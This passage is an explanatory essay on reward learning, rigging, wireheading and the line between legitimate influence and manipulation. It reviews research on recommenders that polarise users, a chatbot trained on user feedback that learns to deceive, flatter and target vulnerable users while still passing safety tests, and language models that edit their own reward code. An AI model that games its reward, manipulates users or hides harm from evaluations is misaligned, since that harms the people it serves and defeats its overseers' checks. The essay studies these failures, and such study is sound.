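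The revision of Everitt and Hutter's paper also blurs a distinction that matters to Armstrong, between uninfluenceable and unriggable processes. It says that he and his co-authors call a process uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does, but they call such a process unriggable, which is a weaker condition. The chess player that swaps the two reward functions before the coin toss leaves the expected output unchanged, yet it still loses on purpose.

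### Agents that can reach their own parts

Majha and colleagues define wireheading by what the agent acts on. They call an agent *dualistic* if its actions directly affect only the state of the environment. They call it *partially embedded* if its actions can also directly affect its own parts, such as its observations, its rewards, its beliefs or the functions that produce them. A partially embedded agent is vulnerable to wireheading if it chooses to behave differently from a dualistic agent. In the formal version, the two agents' sets of policies must differ in every environment outside a class of simple ones. If the sets have no policy in common, the partially embedded agent is *strongly* vulnerable.

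They illustrated this with a simulated agent that approximates AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The agent searched square grids, from 7 to 20 squares wide, for reward dispensers. It could also step on a blue square that changed how it worked. In one version, this replaced every later reward with the largest feasible number, roughly $10^{16}$. Other versions changed the agent's reward function, its observations or the function that produced them, so that every place counted as gold or looked like it. Because of their limited computing power, the agents sometimes failed to use the blue square, but those that planned far enough ahead used it consistently.

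To a planning agent, the blue square is just another square that leads to a lot of reward. Visiting it counts as wireheading because Majha and colleagues drew the agent's boundary to include the reward signal. They acknowledge that it is hard to decide where the state of the world ends and the agent's observation begins.

By this definition, neither the password bot nor the child who chooses which parent to ask is wireheading, since both act only on the environment. An agent doesn't need access to its own parts to rig what it learns from people. But Majha and colleagues weren't trying to classify such cases. In their diagrams, a person writes the reward function before the agent starts and has no further role, so the agent has no human feedback to rig.

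They also admit that their definition may cover changes people would welcome, such as an agent improving how it makes observations. A robot that wipes soup off its lens acts on one of its own parts, but it would be odd to call that wireheading.

### Each without the other

In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Koen Holtman described an agent whose reward function measures how much its human teacher smiles over the whole history. Its learning process gives this function a probability of 1 whatever happens, so the process is uninfluenceable and therefore unriggable. But the agent still has a strong incentive to inject its teacher with drugs that cause smiling. If the designers chose smiles as a sign that the teacher was satisfied, this is wireheading by Armstrong's definition, because the drugs break the connection between smiling and satisfaction.

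Holtman concluded that this line of mathematics is probably a dead end, because a property called "uninfluenceable" doesn't stop the agent from influencing its teacher. He wanted further constraints, perhaps from a model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. He also thought it more natural to look for useful constraints on the environment before looking for constraints on the agent's learning. In his view, the problem can arise wherever rewards are defined indirectly, so it isn't really a machine learning problem.

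Holtman's example doesn't contradict the theorems, and "dead end" seems too strong, since he said he might still want agents to have the property. But he is right that a designer can't prevent wireheading just by preventing rigging.

A process can also be riggable without any wireheading. Suppose the kitchen robot has instructions to remove crumbs, and it notices that the table is also covered in germs. If it tells its owner, she will ask it to disinfect the table as well. If it doesn't, she will leave the instructions as they are. The robot's policy therefore affects which reward function it learns, so the process is riggable. But the owner's new instructions still reflect what she wants, probably better than the old ones did, so no measurement has failed.

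An agent in Armstrong's framework only maximises the value of its learning process, so the robot will mention the germs if the new instructions would earn it more reward. If they would earn it less, it will say nothing, and its owner will go on eating at a table covered in germs. A defender of Armstrong's claim therefore couldn't rely on the reply that a riggable process only gives the robot an opportunity, and that the robot isn't rigging anything if it mentions the germs for its owner's benefit. But when the robot does mention the germs, its report is true and its owner welcomes it, so it would be strange to call this wireheading just because the robot gains from it.

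## Where does legitimate influence end and manipulation begin?

When the kitchen robot tells its owner about the germs, it changes its own goal by telling her something true, and she is glad to know it. Most people would object if it changed its goal by frightening or flattering her. The formal tests don't separate these cases, because they concern what happens to the agent's goal and ignore how the person came to change her mind. Consider four examples:

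- A doctor tells a patient that an operation carries a 5% risk of a stroke. The patient, who had wanted the operation, decides against it.
- A video recommender earns reward for viewing time. Over several months, it moves a viewer from documentaries to prank videos, which hold her attention for longer.
- An assistant earns reward when its user approves of its answers. It praises his weak business plan, and he approves.
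- A financial adviser has a client who has never thought about what her savings are for. She would say yes to "Would you like your money to grow?" and also to "Would you like your money to be safe?" The adviser finds growth easier to deliver, so it asks about growth.

If each of the four then pursues whatever goal the person has expressed, all four learning processes are riggable, because each can predict how the person will respond and decide whether to prompt that response. A designer who ruled out every riggable process would rule out both the doctor and the flatterer.

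### Why correction conflicts with unriggability

People usually want to be able to correct an agent while it works. But as Armstrong writes in *Reward function learning*, anything that involves human feedback is generally riggable, because the agent's actions affect the feedback. This includes most versions of an approval-directed agent, which does whatever it expects its overseer to approve of.

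Suppose the kitchen robot can clean with water or with bleach, and its owner has never thought about bleach. If she smells bleach, there is an 80% chance she will tell the robot never to use it again. If the robot uses water, the subject won't come up. The probability that the robot learns a goal forbidding bleach is 0.8 under the bleach policy and 0 under the water policy, so the learning process is riggable. But the robot hasn't manipulated its owner, and she would be worse off if she couldn't object.

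The designers could settle the question of bleach before the robot starts, but only if they thought of it. Correction is most useful for problems nobody foresaw, and in those cases a person's objection often depends on what the agent has just done. Designers who want to keep this kind of correction therefore have to accept some rigging, and they need another way to tell which rigging is acceptable.

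### What a question does to the person who answers it

In the comments on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong lists three things that happen when an AI system asks a person about her preferences. The system learns about them, the person learns about them, and she forms new ones. He thinks nobody can cleanly separate these effects. Designers need the new preferences, because the existing ones are too messy, contradictory and incomplete to guide a system. But a system can also manipulate people by giving them new preferences, and to a lesser extent by helping them discover old ones. Armstrong knows of no clear concept of manipulation that distinguishes it from helping people sort out what they want.

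The adviser's question about growth could have all three effects. The adviser learns that the client is open to growth. The client may realise that she had been vaguely hoping to buy a house. She also now wants growth, which she didn't want an hour ago.

In one commenter's proposal, a person rates examples of possible situations and a program learns to predict the ratings, so the learned values depend only on the ratings. The commenter thought that designers could prevent manipulation by making the system choose questions for their *value of information*, which is how much better it expects to do once it has the answer. Armstrong replied that the system might search for a series of questions that would end with the person asking for a lobotomy and a life of drugged pleasure, because those answers would be extremely valuable to it.

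The commenter answered that a question has little information value if the system already knows what the person will say. Suppose the adviser gets 10 points for the right plan and none for the wrong one, and considers growth and safety equally likely to be right. Without asking, it expects 5 points. An honest answer would raise this to 10, so the question is worth 5 points. The adviser would learn nothing from a leading question that gets a yes from every client, so that question would be worth 0 points.

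Armstrong replied that this is the entire problem if the designers have programmed "ask a human" as an endorsement and not as a way to get information. The system then needs the answer even when it can predict it, which is why the agent on the grid walked to its mother and back to hear an answer that never varied. If the adviser's process works this way, a predictable yes raises the value of the growth plan from 5 points to 10, just as an honest answer would. The commenter wanted a system that never expects its questions to shift its estimates on average, and Armstrong pointed out that this is his definition of an unriggable process.

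The commenter's proposal works better when there is a settled fact to find out. If the client had decided years ago to keep her savings safe, a system that understood leading questions would give little weight to her yes. But like the owner who would have agreed to either pizza or soup, she has no earlier view, so the adviser can't use the value of information to decide whether it should create a preference for growth or for safety.

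### When preferences change along the way

If a person's preferences change while an agent is acting, somebody has to decide which of them the agent should satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model that makes this choice explicit. At each step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$ and the person is in a state of mind $\theta_t$. The agent's action $a_t$ can change both, with probabilities

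$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each state of mind has its own reward function, $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. It scores every possible step, including steps the person would go through in a different state of mind. In practice, this function is whatever the best available technique would learn from the person at that moment, so it reflects her moods, beliefs and biases along with her preferences.

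In this model, an agent influences a person if its actions change the probabilities of how her state of mind will evolve, compared with doing nothing. This definition is neutral, so it covers doctors as well as flatterers.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it then stops, he returns to normal. The normal Bob gives 10 points to a step in which the system does nothing and −100 to a step in which it shows him conspiracy theories. The conspiracy theorist gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to showing them. The total over three steps therefore depends on which version of Bob scores them.

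| Who judges the three steps | Conspiracy theories every time | Nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 300 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

In the third row, which is the least obvious, Bob hates the first video, which scores −100, but he has changed by the time he sees the next two, which score 100 each. A system that maximises his satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him, although he would have objected if asked first.

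Most readers will probably side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is tired. If the trainer should nudge Diana and the other system should leave Bob alone, no rule that uses only the mathematical structure can be right about both.

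The example is less decisive than it looks, because the paper rates leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable and describes the nudge as hard to assess. But other pairs of cases plausibly have the same structure and call for different answers.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment that differ in how they determine whose preferences count. The table shows what each notion implies in Bob's case, assuming he starts out normal and the interaction lasts at least three steps.

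| Notion | Which preferences count | Verdict on Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | those he has at each step | convert him | rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | those he ends up with | convert him | ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | those he starts with | leave him alone | can stop people from changing their minds |
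| Natural shifts reward | those he would have had without the system | leave him alone | can't help people improve on how they would have changed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | current ones, if they evolve as they would have without the system | leave him alone | forbids good influence too |
| Myopic reward | current ones, looking one step ahead | leave him alone | still allows harmful influence that pays off at once |
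| Privileged reward | one set that the designers choose | depends on the choice | requires designers to know which set is right |
| ParetoUD | all the sets he could come to have | leave him alone | often permits only inaction |

Several of these resemble methods already in use. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Training a language model on people's judgements of its finished answers resembles final reward, because the model can persuade people before they judge. Designers who learn a reward function first and then train an agent on it may in effect be using initial reward.

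With initial reward, an agent gains nothing from making a person easier to please later, but it can still hold people to the preferences they started with. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers by chance, it will convert him again. Serving initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there. An assistant that uses natural shifts reward will do the same, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

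A system that optimizes myopic reward recommends clickbait to a user who still trusts its recommendations, because she enjoys it now and the reward doesn't count her later disappointment.

Under ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, a policy passes if it scores at least as well as inaction on every reward function the person could come to have. The agent then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy improves on. In Bob's case, only inaction passes, because the normal Bob likes inaction best. Only inaction passes for Diana's trainer too, which makes the trainer useless.

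Even when everyone agrees on the outcome, the method may be questionable. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this, and the authors find it hard to say whether it is acceptable.

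The results depend on invented numbers. If the normal Bob gave the first video −1,000 points, converting him over three steps would no longer raise the total score. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and Carroll and colleagues point out that each could keep choosing larger numbers to outweigh the other's forever. The numbers would settle the matter only if a point meant the same to both Bobs, and the same condition applies to the child comparing banking with medicine.

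The examples prove that each notion can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. They also don't rule out an acceptable compromise for a particular system. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that designers can find one, because people often manage to help each other without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Four marks of manipulation

The model evaluates influence by its results, but the word "manipulation" usually also refers to how an agent gets them. An earlier paper, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), examines systems that might manipulate people without their designers intending it. It finds that possible definitions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

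A system has an *incentive* to do something if doing it increases its reward during training. In a causal graph of the video recommender, arrows run from each recommendation to the viewer's tastes, and from her tastes to her later viewing time, which is the reward. The recommender therefore has an incentive to change her tastes. That incentive isn't enough to make its influence manipulative, because a program that orders mathematics exercises also has an incentive to change what its students believe, and needs one to be useful. Manipulation doesn't require an incentive either, since a language model can pick up manipulative behaviour just by imitating the novels and web pages it learned from.

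A system has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. Henry Ashton has proposed a more exact test, under which a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. This excludes a system that does something manipulative once, by chance, while trying out different actions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) likewise favours including intent because it separates accidents from a systematic pattern.

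But it is hard to check what a neural network foresees, and people can do harm without planning it. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a human manipulator need not intend to manipulate; it is enough to pursue an aim and be reckless about the means. A recommender that raises viewing time by whatever works seems to fit this description better than Ashton's.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. They say that influence a person knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. But it isn't clear what she has to be unaware of. A viewer may know that a recommender chose her videos without knowing what its designers trained it to do. Researchers also can't just ask her whether the system changed her, because the question may prompt her to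 say yes.

Finally, an action does *harm* if the person would have been better off overall without it. Judging this requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. The viewer might have used a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no videos at all, and her tastes might have changed for the worse in any of these cases. Some influence that people call manipulative may also be beneficial. For example, making donation the default on an organ donation form can greatly increase the number of donors, largely because people don't bother to opt out.

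*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives a more recent definition that leaves out some of these marks. It describes manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, while persuasion can work through reasons they can consciously evaluate. It says manipulation is *often* covert, which allows for manipulation that is open.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

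There seem to be good reasons to leave that room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists ways a man called Irving could get Tonya to do what he wants. He could nag her, or make it clear that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she refuses. Tonya can see what he is doing and doesn't accept it, but she still has a choice, so calling this coercion would be odd. He could also make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, or exaggerate something she already fears.

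The main philosophical accounts of what such tactics have in common treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) describes manipulation as getting people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. That description also fits the doctor's influence on the patient, who wasn't initially inclined to refuse the operation, so some such condition is necessary to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence.

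Defining manipulation as bypassing reason explains why the doctor isn't manipulating the patient, since she gives the patient a fact to weigh. But the definition misses some cases. A politician might put biblical phrases into his speeches so that religious voters will think he shares their faith and reason from "he is one of us" to "he will represent us". If he is pretending, he manipulates them through their reasoning. The definition may also cover too much. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet works on smokers' emotions and may tell them nothing new, yet Carroll and colleagues don't think it is clearly manipulative.

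The trickery account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes as the most influential, deals with both examples. On this account, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator regards as the norms of belief, desire or emotion. The politician wants voters to believe something that he knows is false. A health official who thinks that smokers *should* be frightened isn't tricking them. The account also covers manipulation by telling the truth. Someone who wants to stop you boarding a plane might accurately tell you about several recent crashes to make you more afraid than he thinks you should be.

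On this account, whether an act is manipulative depends on the influencer's own standards, so Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the account influencer-centred. A fanatic who sincerely believes that everyone should be terrified of foreigners therefore isn't manipulating the people he terrifies. One could reply that he is only mistaken, but that is harder to say of a recommender, which may have no view about what its viewers should want. A system without standards can't try to make anyone violate them, so on this account it could never manipulate, however skilfully it exploited people's weaknesses. *Interpersonal Manipulation* also rejects the trickery account, although it grants that the account explains many standard cases.

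If manipulation is pressure that falls short of force, Irving manipulates Tonya when he nags or sulks, because he makes it unpleasant for her to refuse. But flattering her doesn't make refusing unpleasant, and neither does making her doubt her own judgement. Combining the accounts, so that manipulation is trickery or pressure, would cover more of Irving's tactics but still leave out the recommender.

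### When may an agent change what people value?

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that people's values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Preventing a legitimate change can also be a serious fault. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences at the start, when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns when he might otherwise have questioned them.

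Ammann suggests judging a change by how far the person determined it herself. By this criterion, the patient who weighs a risk and changes her mind has changed legitimately, and the viewer who drifts into prank videos probably hasn't. The criterion is harder to apply to somebody who signs a contract that will stop her future self from acting on different values. Her present self fully determined the arrangement, but her future self may feel trapped by it. Values acquired in childhood are also a problem, because people had little say in choosing them. If lack of self-determination made a value illegitimate, most people would have to doubt many of their deepest values.

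Another possibility is to ask people which preferences they want to have. Ashton has explored this idea with Matija Franklin. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to lose that desire. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask users how much time they want to spend on the site next month, take the answers into account, and ask afterwards whether they approved of any change. This would base the judgement on what users say they want, but a company that profits from their attention might not want to ask, and nobody should act on some of the answers they might give.

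Influence can change these preferences as well. The normal Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he does become one, he wants the system always to show them, even if he later recovers. Asking each version of Bob about the other therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement. Asking people afterwards whether they approve of the influence is no safer. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that she will be more satisfied if it soothes her worries about her health. She ends up eating badly, but she is content and grateful for the help.

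Asking beforehand would have protected Alice, but it would also have kept Diana on the sofa. In the 2024 model, a person's reward function can't directly score changes to itself, and the paper suggests allowing this. Alice could then object to being soothed, whatever she eats. Someone would still have to decide whether her earlier or later objections count.

### Where the criteria disagree

The table applies all these criteria to the doctor, the recommender, the flattering assistant and the financial adviser. "Yes" means the criterion counts towards calling the behaviour manipulation. Some of the answers are debatable.

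| Criterion | Doctor | Recommender | Flatterer | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learning process is riggable | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Some version of the person would prefer inaction | yes, if beliefs count | yes | yes, if he wanted honesty | no |
| Incentive to change the person | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Intent | yes | unclear | unclear | yes |
| Covertness | no | yes | yes | partly |
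| Harm | no | depends on the comparison | yes, if he invests | unclear |
| Bypasses reason | no | yes | partly | no |
| Trickery | no | no, if it has no standards | yes, if it rates the plan as weak | only if it thinks safety matters more |
| Pressure | no | no | no | no |
| Little self-determination | no | yes | yes | unclear |
| Goes against preferences about preferences | no | depends when one asks | probably | she has none |

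If the doctor's hospital rewards her for keeping patients well informed, she has an incentive to change what they believe, and she intends to do so. On incentive and intent alone, the case against her is clearer than the case against the recommender, which may have developed its strategy without planning it. A law that required proof of intent might therefore miss the recommender. On covertness, the case against the recommender is clearer, because the doctor's patients know what she is telling them and why.

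ParetoUD can also produce an odd result for the doctor. Before the patient hears about the risk, she rates giving up the operation as a loss, so one version of her would prefer the doctor to say nothing. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change of reward function, which would solve the problem. But they think it is very hard to separate beliefs from preferences in what people tell a system. The flattered user, for example, has a new belief about his business plan and a new desire to invest in it that depends on that belief.

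The criteria conflict least over the flattering assistant. Its praise is false, the user doesn't know why he is getting it, and he would probably have asked for an honest opinion. The main doubt is about what goes on inside the system. If the assistant has learned to produce praise without assessing the plan, it isn't trying to make him believe something it rates as false, so strictly speaking it isn't tricking him, though he is about to lose his savings either way.

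The adviser is the hardest case because the client had no preference to override. The adviser told her nothing false, put no pressure on her and asked a question she could answer sensibly. If both plans are better than leaving the money in a drawer by both standards, even ParetoUD permits the influence. The problem seems to be that the adviser chose the question because growth was easier for it to deliver.

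This suggests another test, which is whether the agent would have behaved the same way if a different answer had suited it better. An honest doctor would mention the risk whether or not an operation was more convenient for her. The recommender would promote documentaries if those held the viewer's attention longer, the assistant would criticise the plan if criticism won approval, and the adviser would ask about safety if safety were easier. Only the doctor passes this test, which a designer could run on a system by changing the rewards and retraining it.

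This test doesn't define manipulation, however. A fanatic who frightens people about foreigners would pass it, because he would do so whatever he stood to gain. An adviser that gained nothing from either answer would still have to ask about growth or safety first, and its client would still say yes to whichever it asked about first.

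## Do trained AI systems shape the signals they are judged by?

Most of the agents discussed so far are theoretical, and the theory assumes they plan with some idea of where their feedback or reward comes from. Training makes behaviours more or less probable depending on how much reward followed them. It doesn't directly give a system the ability to plan this way, and people disagree about what kind of agent it produces.

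### Does training produce an agent that pursues reward?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained AI systems usually don't shape the signals they are judged by. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward without eating it.

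Turner expects that trained agents won't primarily value reward in this way, because training uses reward only to strengthen whatever led to it. The kitchen robot may end up with a habit of wiping or a preference for clean tables, without any idea that it receives a reward. It would then have no reason to tape a photograph over its lens. If Turner is right, the theory of rigging describes an agent that ordinary training seldom produces.

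Turner limited the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to the rewards it earned, without building a model of the world to plan with. A chess program that searches possible continuations for the highest predicted score does aim at the score. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the essayist Gwern disputed Turner's wider claim and held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Its author asks for proofs or experiments that would show how broad that range is.

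Leo Gao's reply to Turner, *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, is more relevant to rigging. Gao agrees that training doesn't by default produce a policy with reward as its objective, but argues that an agent can wirehead without that objective. Suppose an assistant's replies vary at random and a few open with a compliment. Users approve of those replies slightly more often, so the training algorithm makes compliments slightly more likely. After thousands of rounds the assistant compliments everyone, although it has never predicted a rating.

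A system can exploit a grader's mistakes without further training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimising a language model: changing its weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompts. The same failure can arise in all three. For example, if a developer generates a hundred answers and keeps the one that a flawed grader scores highest, that answer may have been chosen because of the flaw, even though the model hasn't changed.

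Habit and the pursuit of reward look the same under training conditions, so researchers have to change the conditions to tell them apart. They could tell the complimenting assistant that its grader now marks compliments down. An assistant pursuing reward would stop, while one acting from habit would continue. They could also give the assistant access to a file containing its score, if it had never encountered such a file in training. Neither test is conclusive, since an assistant might drop the compliments because it infers from the new grading what people want. But most experiments so far show only that a system influences its signal under training conditions, which can't separate the two explanations.

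### Influence without foresight

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners whose outputs change the data they will meet later. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by acquiring more predictable users. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and *pursued* if the learner does it. A designer may therefore be relying on an incentive to stay hidden without knowing it exists.

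In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent half a point more in the current round, whatever it did in the last one, but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues had the agents learn from the current reward alone, so the intended behaviour was to defect. An agent that cooperated was giving up reward now to improve its own future circumstances, much as a recommender might do by changing its users.

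With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and varies settings such as the learning rate. The game and the rewards stayed the same. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner's training still ignored future rewards, but the replacement step favoured high scorers, and learners that had cooperated in the past were more likely to score highly.

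A second test, in which a program predicts two random numbers, gave the same pattern. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary learners guessed zero, while population-based training often led to the less accurate guess above 0.5.

Krueger and colleagues' most surprising result didn't need a population. A Q-learning agent that gave no weight to future reward still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its reward in each round also depended on its previous move, which it usually repeated, so it usually got 0 when it cooperated and −1/2 when it defected. It therefore estimated about the same reward for cooperating as for defecting, although defecting would have earned a higher reward in every round.

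These agents were too simple to plan anything. In the experiments with population-based training, an agent's whole policy for the game was a single number, its probability of defecting. The experiments show that training can produce influence over future scores without foresight, and that a designer can cause this by changing only the training method. The learners all changed the situation to which the scoring rule applied and left the rule itself unchanged.

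### Recommenders that change their audience

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which articles people will click. In the simulation, showing an article to users of one type increases their interest in its topic, and users visit more often if the top article interests them. The researchers wanted to know whether population-based training would increase this drift in interests. Drift alone would not show an effect of training, because it is built into the simulation.

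Over 20 trials, population-based training made accuracy rise faster, users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. In a typical run, only one kind of user remained after a few hundred steps. Above 60% accuracy, learners with population-based training also caused more drift than ordinary learners of the same accuracy. Below 60% they caused less, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good at its job before it can benefit from changing its users. Moving learners between copies of the environment had almost eliminated the problem in the two simpler tests, but it didn't work well here.

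Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that optimises over a longer period. It makes 30 recommendations to one of five simulated users, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns reward for clicks. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Showing partisan users articles from the opposing side raises their chance of clicking articles from their own side, up to 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies of social media in which contact with opposing views sometimes increased polarisation, but they stress that the rule is much simpler than the real effect.

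If the program showed the strong left user only left-wing articles, it would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose that ten right-wing articles were enough to push her to the 75% limit. The program would get about one click from those ten and 15 from the next 20, all left-wing, for a total of 16, so it would get more clicks by annoying her first.

The program learned a strategy of this kind through Q-learning. For roughly the first quarter of the recommendations, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user's tastes couldn't shift in this simulation, and the program gave him what he already liked. It used the same three phases on users who weren't in its training, including some with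 more extreme views.

The program scored only slightly higher by polarising people. A crude strategy that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the best-performing source scored about as well. Yet when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the program several times, it kept learning to polarise. They used a form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best strategy, so the experiment shows what the best strategy was in this small simulation. A commercial recommender with a neural network and millions of users might never find such a strategy, or might find a worse one.

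Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the program didn't tamper with its reward, because its reward function turned clicks into numbers the same way throughout. The program changed the users, who are part of its environment. Kasirzadeh and Evans also define exploitation without mentioning intent. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations couldn't affect anyone's preferences. Researchers can check this in a simulation by switching the effect off and training again, without having to decide what the program foresaw.

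### Language models and the thumbs-up button

Companies that offer chatbots can collect feedback from users for free, and they have commercial reasons to train on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns from such training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had it talk to users played by other language models. After each round, they trained it to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated. The experiment covered 28 situations in four groups, with about 128,000 opening prompts in all.

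| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned | How it got the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a temptation, such as drugs | support for giving in | to encourage the user | exploited an existing wish for support |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | no mention of the error | to claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip | gave the user false information, or changed what the user wanted |
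| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | a pleasant first experience | to leave out the risks | changed the user's decision, and so the later rating |
| A user asks a political question | agreement | to agree with even extreme views | exploited an existing wish for agreement |

At the start of training, the model showed almost none of the harmful behaviour, apart from some bad advice to undecided users and a fair amount of agreement with users' political views. The behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues found similar results with Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model.

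Few real people would thank a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers made most of the users in the first setting sensible. Even when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this because each conversation included some background about the user. Treating the two groups differently was the only way to win approval from both. The vulnerable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints.

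This kind of targeting is hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the models often scored no worse than before training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm, but they improved the model's test scores. The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the data, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming success but learned to steer users away from booking instead.

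The researchers also let some trained models write out their reasoning before replying, which the models hadn't done in training. In this reasoning, the models almost always defended harmful advice as good for the user, and they often expressed a willingness to deceive him for his own benefit. Williams and colleagues don't treat this as evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that led to its answer. They think training had biased the reasoning towards whatever had earned approval. They did observe the same model giving opposite advice to two users who differed only in character, which would be dangerous whatever the explanation.

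Foresight probably played at most a small part. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much.

The main weakness is that the ratings came from other language models, prompted by the researchers, instead of real users. The researchers also call the setting with undecided users unrealistic. Williams and colleagues point to a study of real people by Wen and colleagues (2024), which found that training on human feedback can lead a model to mislead its judges about factual and coding questions. Paid judges should be harder to exploit than users, because the model normally has no information about the individual who will rate its answer and can only learn tricks that work on judges in general.

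### From flattery to a false grade

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether flattering users could lead language models to tamper with their own reward. They trained models on a series of increasingly serious kinds of gaming, starting with flattery, and then gave them a task in which they could edit the code that computed their reward. The models edited it in well under 1% of trials. Williams and colleagues point out that tampering was very rare even though the series was carefully designed to encourage such a progression.

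Those few cases are still interesting because the models changed the signal itself in a way that no stage of training had rewarded. A habit of giving compliments can't explain this, but a broader habit might, such as altering any file that keeps the model from getting a good result. A model could have that habit without valuing reward. The rarity of these cases supports Turner's view, since a reward optimizer with access to its own score should have changed it nearly every time.

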